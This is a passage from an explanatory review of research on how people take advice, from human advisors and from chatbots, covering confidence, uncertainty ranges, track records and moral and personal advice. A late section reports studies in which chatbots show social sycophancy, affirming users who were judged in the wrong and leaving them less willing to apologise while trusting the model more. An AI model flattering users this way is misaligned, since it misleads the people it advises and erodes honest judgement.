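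People often reject advice even when it comes from several advisors. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked students to date 24 historical events, showed them the estimates of two, four or eight other students, and let them answer again, with a bonus for accuracy. The students kept their first answer in 38% of cases with two advisors, 39% with four and 40% with eight. Their first answers were correct less than 5% of the time.

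Yaniv and Milyavsky then compared the students' final answers with the results of several simple rules. With four or eight advisors, a rule they call egocentric trimming fitted best. It drops the one or two opinions furthest from one's own and averages the rest. Suppose the minimum-wage user, who starts at 10%, hears 1%, 2%, 3% and 9% from four advisors. The average of all five opinions is 5%. Egocentric trimming drops the 1% and gives 6%. Trimming by consensus, which drops the opinion furthest from the centre of the group, removes the user's own 10% and gives 3.75%.

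Trimming by consensus and taking the median were the most accurate rules for the historical dates with four or eight advisors. Advice cut the students' errors by 27% with two advisors and 33% with eight, but they would have cut them further by applying either rule mechanically. Consensus trimming works in this task because some students guess wildly. Yaniv and Milyavsky acknowledge that an outlying opinion isn't always wrong. On some questions, the outlier may be the one person who has read the evidence. People who use egocentric trimming, by contrast, discard the advice most likely to correct a large mistake of their own.

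### Why people discount advice

Yaniv explains this by saying that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the advisor's, so their own looks better supported. If so, people who know little should take more advice, because they have fewer reasons of their own. Yaniv and Milyavsky found this in a second experiment, in which 75 participants each saw one estimate close to their own and one far from it. Participants who weighted all three opinions equally would have given their own a weight of 0.33. The more knowledgeable half gave it 0.83 and the less knowledgeable half 0.60.

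A 2011 test by Soll and Mannes, described in Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, counts against this explanation. Soll and Mannes showed participants their own first estimate beside an advisor's, but secretly swapped the labels on some questions. If people favour their own estimate because they know the reasons for it, they should have favoured it even when it was labelled as the advisor's. Instead, participants gave more weight to whichever number they believed was theirs. They may have thought up reasons for that number once they took it for their own, but the reasons behind their original estimate cannot explain the result.

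Perhaps people think they are better than the average advisor. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, with 89 participants at the University of Milano-Bicocca. Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, marked the direction in which some of the dots were moving together, and stated how likely they were to be right. They then saw a simulated agent's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. Each participant completed 54 rounds with each of seven agents. The researchers built the agents from the participant's own scores, so that one was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, another was 20 points less accurate, and others differed only in how they expressed confidence.

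Participants in the first experiment estimated their own accuracy at 55% on average and the agents' at 56%. Yet they gave the agents' answers a mean weight of 0.36, when 0.5 would have been right because the two sides were about equally accurate.

In a second experiment, a screen before each block told participants how accurate they and the agent were. They gave the agent's advice a mean weight of 0.35. Participants gained most from the agent that was 20 points better, improving by 17 points, but they would have scored 4 points higher by copying its answers. The best possible combination of their answers and the agent's would have added about 10 points to their final score.

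Zonca and colleagues blame people's general preference for their own answers and their failure to apply what they know about an advisor to the question at hand. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this failure to admitting that an expert usually knows more, but deciding a little too often that this case is an exception.

Overconfidence may help explain why people favour their own answers even when they think an advisor is their equal. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence in their answers was 69%, but only 46% of those answers were right. The more overconfident participants were, the more they discounted the advice. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can judge an advisor fairly overall and still feel too sure of each answer as they give it.

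People may also stick to an answer because they have committed to it. Yaniv and Milyavsky can't rule this out, but they doubt it explains much of what they saw, because their participants answered in private, didn't justify their answers to anyone and earned money for improving. They also cite a 1995 experiment by Sniezek and Buckley in which people who formed an opinion before seeing advice were less likely to change it, but were also more accurate than people who saw the question and the advice together.

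Jaquiery questions whether discounting advice is a mistake. Participants would earn more in the laboratory if they took more advice, but they bring habits from a world where advisors may be careless or have their own interests. Someone who has to live with a decision has also usually thought harder about it than their advisor. In Jaquiery's computer simulations, agents evolved to discount advice when advisors sometimes misled them, when the advice was noisy, or when they couldn't tell what an advisor's expressions of confidence meant.

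Jaquiery also tested how people respond to the risk of being misled. Participants dated historical events with help from two advisors whose advice came from the same formula. They were told that one advisor would always try to help and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. Before giving a final answer, they rated each piece of advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive. Even when they rated advice as honest, they gave it more weight if it came from the trusted advisor (0.67) than if it came from the suspect one (0.48). This comparison included only 15 people. A follow-up that replaced the two advisors with two groups found a similar but less certain gap (0.55 against 0.44).

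These results show that people adjust their caution to the situation, but not that they are cautious by default, which Jaquiery admits is still speculation. The Milan experiments also limit how far the argument can justify discounting. The agents there were openly artificial and had no motive to mislead, and participants saw the right answer after every round, yet they kept discounting. Caution learned elsewhere could explain the habit, but discounting made these participants less accurate. A user facing a chatbot of unknown quality has more reason to discount its advice than someone who has just read that the advisor is 20 points more accurate.

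### When confidence persuades

In 2004 Price and Stone asked people to compare two stock advisors over 24 forecasts. Both advisors always predicted the same direction and were right 18 times, but one was more confident. When the moderate advisor gave a share a 65% chance of rising, the confident one gave it 80%. Participants preferred the confident advisor. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic, meaning that people treat an advisor's confidence as a sign of accuracy.

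By contrast, Tenney and colleagues found in experiments in 2007 and 2008 that an error damaged a confident witness's credibility far more than a hesitant one's. Their participants judged witnesses in invented court cases. Tenney and colleagues concluded, in what is called the calibration hypothesis, that people presume a confident source is accurate until they can check, and then find sources credible when their confidence matches their accuracy.

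In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suspected that the two results differed because checking had been easier in Tenney's studies. They asked 184 people, most of them students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound bands between 90 and 230 pounds, for example 80% to one band and 20% to the next. They then received advice from someone who, they were told, had seen a full-body picture. The advisor named one band and stated a level of confidence in it. Participants revised their guess, learned the person's true weight, and earned tickets for a $100 lottery based on their accuracy.

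Each participant had one of four invented advisors. Two expressed high confidence, averaging 95%, and two expressed low confidence, averaging 30%. In each pair, one advisor named the correct band for all five of the first photographs, and the other was wrong every time, by two to four bands. For the next five photographs, every advisor gave correct advice without stating a confidence level, and participants received no feedback. At the end, participants rated their advisor's competence, reliability and similar qualities, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 5.

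| Advisor | Stated confidence | Correct on first five photographs | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and accurate | 95% | 5 | 4.00 |
| Hesitant and accurate | 30% | 5 | 3.67 |
| Hesitant and inaccurate | 30% | 0 | 2.84 |
| Confident and inaccurate | 95% | 0 | 2.23 |

Confidence helped the accurate advisor and hurt the inaccurate one, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. But accuracy mattered much more than calibration. Participants clearly preferred the hesitant, accurate advisor to the hesitant, inaccurate one, even though the former was underconfident by 70 percentage points and the latter was overconfident by only 30. If they had cared mainly about how well confidence matched accuracy, they would have preferred the inaccurate advisor.

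Participants gave the accurate advisors' advice an average weight of 0.84, compared with 0.54 for the inaccurate advisors' advice, and the advisors' confidence made no reliable difference. These weights are well above the usual average, probably because participants believed that the advisor had seen a better picture. The formula also ignored direction, so it counted moves away from the advice as influence.

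In a second study with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could check the advisor. One group learned after each of five photographs how far off the advisor had been, another never found out, and a third could buy this feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph.

| Feedback on the advisor | Weight given to confident advisors | Weight given to hesitant advisors |
|---|---|---|
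| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| One lottery ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, participants followed accurate advisors much further than inaccurate ones (0.82 against 0.53), and the difference between confident and hesitant advisors was not statistically significant. Without feedback, accuracy made no difference, and participants moved almost all the way to a confident advisor's answer, even though they rated these advisors' credibility at only 3.54. Participants who could see that a confident advisor was accurate gave a rating of 4.41 but followed the advice no further. People who cannot check a confident advisor may express doubts and follow the advice anyway, which is another reason to measure reliance separately from trust.

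When participants had to give up a ticket to get feedback, they again gave more weight to confident advisors. Those with a confident advisor were also less likely to check the advice, with 35% buying feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant advisor. Participants who never bought feedback gave confident advisors a weight of 0.83 and hesitant ones 0.42. Among buyers, the weights were nearly identical, at 0.67 and 0.68, though buyers may have been more careful people to begin with.

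Participants may have had good reason not to buy feedback. It cost one ticket, half the reward for a perfect answer, and came too late to help with the current photograph. But feedback on a hesitant advisor cost just as much, so the price doesn't explain why participants checked confident advisors less. Following a confident advisor can also be reasonable, as long as the advisor's confidence is justified.

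Price and Stone's participants saw the outcomes and still preferred the bold advisor, so feedback alone does not explain the conflicting results. Sah and colleagues point out that these participants made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake. The two stock advisors' confidence also differed by only 15 points, compared with 65 in the photograph task, so the overconfidence was harder to notice. The bold advisor came closer to the outcome on 18 of 24 occasions, and so looked better when forecasts were judged one at a time.

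Each of Sah's advisors kept to roughly one level of confidence, so participants could not learn whether an advisor was more confident when right. Participants in the Milan experiments could learn this, but they made two errors. They gave too much weight to agents that were confident on average, although average confidence did not predict accuracy. They also gave too little weight to an agent's answer when that agent was more confident than usual, even though this was often a sign that the answer was right.

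### Saying "I'm not sure" and giving a range

Sah's hesitant advisors could express doubt only by giving a low number. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated an advisor's confidence from the certainty of the advice. For example, an advisor can say with complete confidence that a team has a 60% chance of winning. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisors.

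Participants thought less of advisors who expressed personal doubt by saying they were "not sure". They did not mark advisors down for describing an uncertain future with a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between an advisor who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice.

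Those studies measured what people thought of advice, not whether they followed it. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), the same two researchers, Gaertig and Simmons, reported 12 further studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of sports games. Everyone saw an advisor's best guess, and half also saw a range. For an American football game, the best guess might be 45 points in total, with a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. The advice came from a statistical model in ten of the studies and from a person in the other two.

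In the ten sports studies, the range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice over their own prediction. The effect was in this direction in nine of the ten studies and statistically significant in five. The effect is small, but it counts against the belief that advisors must hide uncertainty to be persuasive.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range makes an advisor more believable, because everyone knows that games are unpredictable. It also lets people see whether their own guess is reasonable. A chatbot that put job losses at 2%, and probably between zero and 6%, would tell a user who had guessed 10% that their estimate was unlikely as well as different from its own. However, the benefit of a range did not depend on the quality of the advice, even though some participants received guesses that the researchers had made at random, so a range can also make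 bad advice more persuasive.

These findings seem to conflict with the photograph task, where "30% confident" considerably reduced an advisor's influence when participants had no feedback. But an advisor who is 30% sure of a ten-pound band is probably wrong about that band and offers no alternative, whereas one who gives a range of 30 to 60 points is probably right and has shown how far the best guess might miss. Also, a better-informed advisor could know a stranger's weight, so an unsure advisor seems ignorant, but nobody knows next Sunday's score. If these differences explain the results, an advisor who gives a range may lose less credibility on a contested forecast than on a disputed fact that listeners believe an expert should know.

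### Learning who is reliable

People who see how advice turned out learn which advisors to follow. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found in experiments that advisors gain reputations quickly and lose a good one more easily than they earn it. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's baseball studies, participants who first saw 15 of the advisor's past predictions beside the actual results were about 9 percentage points more likely to follow the advice.

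People learn only part of an advisor's reliability from seeing its results. Participants in the first Milan experiment noticed which agent was better than they were and which was worse, but they underestimated both differences. They put the better agent's 20-point advantage at about 10 points and the worse agent's shortfall at about 6. Even after 54 rounds with immediate feedback, they did not reliably notice an agent's discrimination, meaning whether it was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Accuracy is easier to learn because it requires only a count of right and wrong answers. To learn discrimination, a person has to remember how confident the advisor was each time and compare its confidence on right and wrong answers.

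Without feedback, people can still compare the advice with their own answers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, argue that people use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy, especially agreement with answers they feel sure of. This works better than it may sound. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent of the advisor's. An advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree with them when both are right or both are wrong:

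0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

An advisor who is right 60% of the time will agree with the person on 54% of the questions. The better advisor agrees more often, so someone who counts agreements will eventually pick the right one. Counting only the questions they feel sure about helps. If they are right on 90% of those, the better advisor agrees with them on 74% and the other on 58%, which doubles the gap from 8 points to 16.

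The method fails when the person is wrong more often than right. If they are right on only 40% of the questions in some area, the better advisor agrees with them 44% of the time and the worse one 48%, so the worse advisor looks better. The method also fails when an advisor shares the person's errors. An advisor who makes all the same mistakes will always agree, and will look far better than the advisor who is right 80% of the time, despite being right only 70% of the time.

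Pescetelli and Yeung tested how people judge advisors, using simulated advisors on a visual task. When the advisors' errors were independent of the participants', participants with or without feedback could detect subtle differences between advisors, such as how well calibrated the advisors' confidence was. When the errors were correlated, participants without feedback judged advisors differently from those with it, and their judgments were distorted as would be expected if they were counting how often each advisor agreed with them.

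Jaquiery's data suggest that agreement also affects whether people think an advisor is honest. Participants called advice deceptive more often the further it was from their own estimate, and more often when it came from the suspect advisor. When the trusted advisor gave a distant answer, participants often still rated it honest and moved most of the way towards it. Disagreement seems to damage an advisor's credibility more when people already have reason to be suspicious.

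An experiment from Toulouse, reported in January 2026, found that agreement with common beliefs hardly changed perceived quality. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the two need not conflict, because a belief can be common without being the listener's own. In Pescetelli and Yeung's account, an advisor gains trust by agreeing with what the listener thinks, especially what they feel sure of. Agreeing with the majority would then raise trust among people who share the majority's view and lower it among those who don't, and the two effects could largely cancel in an average. A clean test would measure each participant's own belief and how strongly they held it, then vary whether the advice agrees with that belief separately from whether it agrees with the majority.

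### What these tasks leave out

On most political questions, users are like Sah's participants who got no feedback, or those who had to give up a lottery ticket to get it, although reading the studies takes much more effort than giving up a ticket. If the results of the photograph task carry over, users will rely heavily on how confident an advisor sounds and check confident advisors least. The results may not carry over, because people guessing a stranger's weight have no stake in the answer. They had no earlier opinion on it, and their friends won't think less of them for changing their minds.

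Group loyalty is hard to create in a laboratory. Before settling on the honest and suspect advisors, Jaquiery tried sorting participants and advisors into arbitrary groups, but participants saw no difference between advisors from their own group and those from the other. Members of a political party are much more loyal to their group, so an advisor's politics could still matter a great deal.

Bailey and colleagues report that when participants knew nothing special about the advisor, they gave advice a weight of 35% on questions with a definite answer and 55% on "subjective or uncertain" ones. The second group of questions mixed forecasts with matters of opinion, including stock forecasts, coffee sales and ratings of doctors, so the result does not show that people are more open to advice about values. Bailey and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Van Swol in which people took less advice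 on personal taste than on a difficult factual estimate. Neither result covers a moral conviction, such as a belief that the minimum wage should go up.

The advice in these studies was also usually just a number, with no argument for it. Participants in 111 of the 129 samples dealt with their advisor through a computer, and most of these exchanges were anonymous. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what happens when an advisor gives reasons, answers objections or changes position.

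The usual scoring can also hide movement away from the advice, the reaction that matters most in politics. Suppose the user who believes the loss is 10% hears 2%, takes this as proof that the advisor is biased, and moves to 12%. The formula gives a weight of −0.25, but many researchers would record it as zero, the same score as for someone who considered the advice and stayed at 10%.

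## Experiments with chatbots as advisors

Psychologists studied advice from machines long before ChatGPT, and their two best-known findings can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, a tendency to hold mistakes against an algorithm more than against a person. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation, a tendency to prefer an algorithm's advice from the outset. Someone may start out trusting an algorithm more than a person and then lose faith in it faster. But the algorithms in this research mostly gave a number or a yes-or-no answer. A chatbot writes sentences much as a human advisor would, so it was unclear whether people would treat it like other algorithms.

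*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 118 Berkeley undergraduates answered a total of 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects. For each question, students divided 100% confidence among four answers, saw a GPT-3.5 model's recommended answer, and divided their confidence again. Some students read that the advice came from an "AI chatbot", and others read that it came from an "expert". Some also saw a written justification. Everyone then learned the right answer, and the best scorers could win cash.

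Zhang measured the weight of advice as the share of the remaining distance to certainty that a student moved toward the chatbot's answer. A student who gave answer B a 40% probability, then raised it to 62% because the chatbot recommended B, moved 22 of a possible 60 points, a weight of 0.37. The average weight in the study was also 0.37, below the 0.61 that would have produced the best scores. Students discounted the chatbot's advice about as much as people discount advice from each other.

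Neither the label nor the justification significantly changed how much weight students gave the advice, and they gave correct advice hardly more weight than wrong advice. In Zhang's exploratory analyses, however, students who saw justifications gave more weight to correct advice. These analyses also found that when an advisor's apparent accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, students gave its advice about 6 points more weight if they thought it was a chatbot and 5 if they thought it was an expert. That difference is too small to show that they judged chatbots by a different standard.

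The students were poor at judging which subjects the model was good at. They overrated it at elementary mathematics and underrated it in ten other subjects. When they gave its answer a probability of 10% or less, that answer was right 42% of the time. They would have scored better if they had given the model's advice their own average weight on every question, mainly because they alternated between ignoring the advice and trusting it too much.

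Zhang found no effect of the label, and later work on moral and personal questions has found the same. Zhang's result for correctness has turned out to depend on whether people can argue with the chatbot, how sure they are beforehand, and whether anyone tells them the right answer.

### Learning when a chatbot is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled how often the chatbot was right. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence. One question was whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, each in a separate conversation of up to five minutes, and answered them again.

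The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend. In the first four conversations it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates learned the right answer after every conversation, while in the second, 128 undergraduates never learned it. They felt unsure about the fifth question, so about 40% would have switched by chance.

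| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The chatbot's record made a difference only when students received feedback. Even then, 61% of those who had just watched it fail four times out of four switched to its answer. That is remarkably high, because when there are only two options, an advisor that is always wrong shows which one to avoid, so these students should have kept their own answers.

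The third experiment randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not. It also made students much harder to persuade on the fifth question by choosing one that each had answered correctly and felt very sure about (95% on average), so everyone who switched gave up a right answer. Half the students talked with the chatbot, and the others saw only a one-line hint naming its recommended answer.

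| Form of advice | Feedback | Switched, chatbot always right before | Switched, chatbot always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

The students showed no preference for the better chatbot. The gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that they preferred the worse one.

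The 67% is harder to judge because the students who adopted the wrong advice had good reason to. They had just learned that two of their four confident answers were wrong and that the chatbot had been right every time. Across the experiments, answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time. Someone with that record who thinks an advisor is right 80% of the time should be only 23% sure of their answer after the advisor rejects it. The chatbot's good track record made these students easier to mislead the one time it was wrong.

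Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in chatbots starts high and falls only when they see mistakes. The first experiment fits this well. When students disagreed with the always-right chatbot, 80% followed it in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth, which left little room for growth. For the always-wrong chatbot, the figure fell from 56% to 35%. But in the third experiment, students were far more likely to follow the always-right chatbot if they received feedback (67% with it, 38% without). Seeing the chatbot proved right apparently increased their reliance on it, at least on questions where they had a firm opinion.

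The design also removed a cue that people normally have, which is how often an advisor agrees with them. However accurate the chatbot was, it agreed with each student on exactly two of the first four questions, and the student was wrong on two of those four. Counting agreements helps people identify good human advisors, but it would have taught these students nothing. In ordinary life people are probably right about most of the things they feel sure of, so the experiments may understate how much people can learn without feedback.

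Students noticed some of the errors. Even without feedback, those in the second experiment thought the always-right chatbot had made fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong chatbot's reliability 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still followed it. They couldn't tell why it was wrong, and considered unintentional error about as likely as an instruction to mislead them.

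### Hints, human advisors and true claims

In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students overall and hints persuaded 17%. But on the main measure, a good record helped hints about as much as it helped conversations. Students may therefore have learned that the chatbot's answer was a good signal, without developing any special trust by talking to it.

In a fourth experiment, American adults recruited online discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. All of them received feedback. They ended up agreeing with the chatbot in 83% of conversations and with the human advisor in 65%. In first conversations where the advisor disagreed with them, the figures were 83% and 50%.

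By the fifth conversation, 90% of participants switched to the chatbot's answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. A human advisor's record may have mattered less because the advisors often didn't understand the answers they had to defend. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they were defending the truth, compared with 5% for the chatbot. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The experiment therefore compares a chatbot with improvising strangers, and is weak evidence of how a chatbot would fare against a human expert.

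Being right helped the chatbot persuade people mainly when they were confident in their own answers. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the chatbot disagreed with the participant and its track record gave no clue to whether it was right. It persuaded the participant in 81% of the conversations where it defended a true answer and 71% of those where it defended a false one. They estimate that defending a true answer raised the success rate by about 1 percentage point when participants were 50% confident and by about 17 points when they were 90% confident. Nearly all of this advantage arose because people who were confidently right were hard to persuade. People who were confidently wrong gave way almost as easily as people who were unsure.

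The advantage of correct advice also depended on conversation. In the third experiment, students without feedback accepted true hints no more often than false ones, but in conversation the chatbot won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. This fits Zhang's finding that students could recognise correct advice only if they saw a justification. People can check an argument if they know enough about the subject.

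Part of the advantage may come from the model. Chatbots abandoned their assigned answer in 8% of conversations when it was false and in only one of 1,467 conversations when it was true. The true answer was also the one the model would have given without an assignment, so the model may just argue better for its own answer. If so, the advantage would disappear on questions the model gets wrong.

Most of these participants were students at one American university, nobody paid them for right answers, and the five conversations took place in a single session. The finding that people fail to learn without feedback comes entirely from those students, because everyone in the adult sample received feedback. The questions were puzzles chosen because people find them hard, such as whether a sourdough starter is half grown on day 5 or day 9, and few people care about the answers. People probably change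 their minds about such things more readily than about the minimum wage. But users seldom get feedback on the minimum wage, so the experiments without feedback are closer to that situation.

### Moral advice: reasons or deference

Researchers can test whether people respond to a chatbot's reasons on a moral question or merely defer to its verdict, even though nobody can supply the right answer afterwards.

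*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

In the first study, 189 British adults read four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice, and the supposed author made no significant difference. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy.

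The second study varied the chatbot's reputation. The 490 participants first asked a chatbot for help with problems of their own choosing, and half received sensible answers while half received nonsense. For example, one person who asked about lazy teammates on a group project was told that daily interpretive dance sessions would help. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the sensible chatbot's advice at 38 and the absurd one's at −33. Both chatbots then gave the same advice about a dilemma that participants had already answered. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever chatbot gave it.

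Ignoring the chatbot's record might be reasonable if people were judging the new advice on its merits. The third study tested whether they were, using 663 participants and three versions of the selfish advice. One gave plausible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another gave no reasons and restated the dilemma to fill the space. The last gave absurd reasons, including that an underpriced laptop might become sentient and feel unappreciated.

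The recommendation alone moved people 7 points towards the selfish option. With good reasons, it moved them roughly 10, but the difference was not statistically significant. With absurd reasons, it moved them 7 points away from that option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice for obvious nonsense and, if they find none, accept it without needing the reasons. Krügel and colleagues also found that adding a justification made ChatGPT's moral advice no more persuasive.

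This evidence for deference is suggestive, but even the bare recommendation included a reason. It told participants to sell the laptop "for more money" and reminded them of the $300 offer, which is the main argument for the selfish choice. Some people may have thought the argument through for themselves. No group answered twice without advice, so part of the 7-point shift could also come from reconsidering the question. Although the researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, the backfire shows that participants were reading the advice.

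### Money and personal decisions

People may change a rating on a scale more easily than a decision with real consequences. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues (572 participants, including the human advisors), lottery winners would actually receive or give away the money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human advisors, but the two did not differ significantly in their effect on donations, even when the researchers adjusted for what people had planned to give before the conversation. Those plans accounted for about two thirds of the variation in final donations.

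The evidence for no difference is stronger when chatbots are compared with people than when they are compared with no advice. In Maier and colleagues' Bayesian analysis, the data were about five times as likely if chatbots and people had the same effect as if their effects differed. For chatbots against no advice, the ratio was only 2.4, so a modest effect remains possible. Any such effect probably reduced giving, since the group advised by the chatbot donated least.

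People report much more influence when researchers ask about advice on their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it.

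In the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the personal conversations added about 16 percentage points. Nobody checked what participants had done, and someone who received several suggestions might honestly answer yes after trying one. Some may already have been planning to do what the chatbot suggested, although participants were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. The study had no human advisors, so it can't show whether people follow a chatbot more readily than a friend.

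High stakes didn't make people noticeably more cautious. More than 60% said they had followed advice even when the recommended action was hard to reverse or had serious consequences. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user slightly raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group immediately after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so people with the energy to act on a suggestion may have been starting to feel better already.

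### When agreement stops being a sign of quality

People who can't check an advisor often judge it by how far it agrees with them. This works if the advisor forms its opinion independently, which a sycophantic chatbot does not do. A user who is right 70% of the time and an independent chatbot that is right 80% of the time agree on 62% of yes-or-no questions. If the chatbot instead repeats the user's view half the time, its accuracy falls to 75% but agreement rises to 81%, so a user who judges it by agreement will think it has improved.

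The user should also learn less from each agreement by the sycophantic chatbot. If the user is 70% sure of an answer, agreement from the independent chatbot should raise this to 90%, but agreement from the sycophantic one should raise it only to 78%. Disagreement from either chatbot should lower the user's confidence equally, to 37%, because the sycophantic one disagrees only when it is giving its own opinion.

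Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common what they call social sycophancy is and how it affects people. In social sycophancy, a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. It can do this while contradicting what the user literally said. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" rejects the statement but flatters the user.

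Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these posts.

Maier and colleagues object that Reddit is argumentative and so a harsh standard of comparison. Cheng and colleagues report similar results with judgments from paid online workers. The donation experiment avoids the problem because its human advisors had the same task as the chatbot in the same kind of conversation. Its chatbot was a more recent model than those in Cheng's tests, but it still affirmed participants far more often than the human advisors did.

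Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to be supportive or critical. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

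Participants also rated the supportive replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford University's account of the research (2026) suggests that participants couldn't tell when a model was being too agreeable, partly because it rarely told them outright that they were right. When one user admitted pretending to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, the model called this "unconventional" and praised the motive in formal, therapeutic language.

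These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies and found that people often read them as approval. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, so participants who felt more in the right were not necessarily mistaken. But the trust ratings are clear evidence that people reward agreement in an advisor. They do the same with human advisors. In the donation experiment, participants who thought their advisor agreed with them found it less manipulative, and the correlation was almost the same for chatbots and people.

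### Answers, ratings, self-reports and money

These studies seem to disagree about how much influence chatbots have, partly because they measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Stated probabilities, with prizes for accuracy | Average weight of 0.37 |
| Jones and colleagues | Final answers to puzzles, without prizes | 21% to 95% switched after a conversation |
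| Landes and colleagues | Moral judgments on a 100-point scale | Shifts of about 7 to 18 points after selfish advice, unless its reasons were absurd |
| Cheng and colleagues | Views of one's own conduct, and trust ratings | 1 to 2 points of 7 more "in the right" after support than after criticism |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Participants' own reports weeks later | 75.6% followed advice, against 59.5% in the control group |
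| Maier and colleagues | Division of a possible lottery prize | No significant difference in donations |

The donation experiment differed from the others both in using real money and in how the chatbot gave advice. Jones, Landes and Cheng assigned the chatbot a side, so everyone in a group heard advice pointing the same way, while Maier's chatbot had no side and adapted to each person. Because of this second difference, the results may not mean that chatbots change what people say but not what they do with their money. Real stakes may still make people more careful, and Jones and colleagues suggest that their participants might have tried harder if right answers had earned a reward.

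An average can stay the same even when advice influences individuals in opposite directions. Suppose one participant plans to give £20 and another £60, and a chatbot advises both to give £35. If the first then gives £30 and the second £50, the average is still £40, although both moved £10 towards the advice. The donation result is therefore good evidence that the chatbot didn't make people much more or less generous overall, but weaker evidence that it didn't influence individuals.

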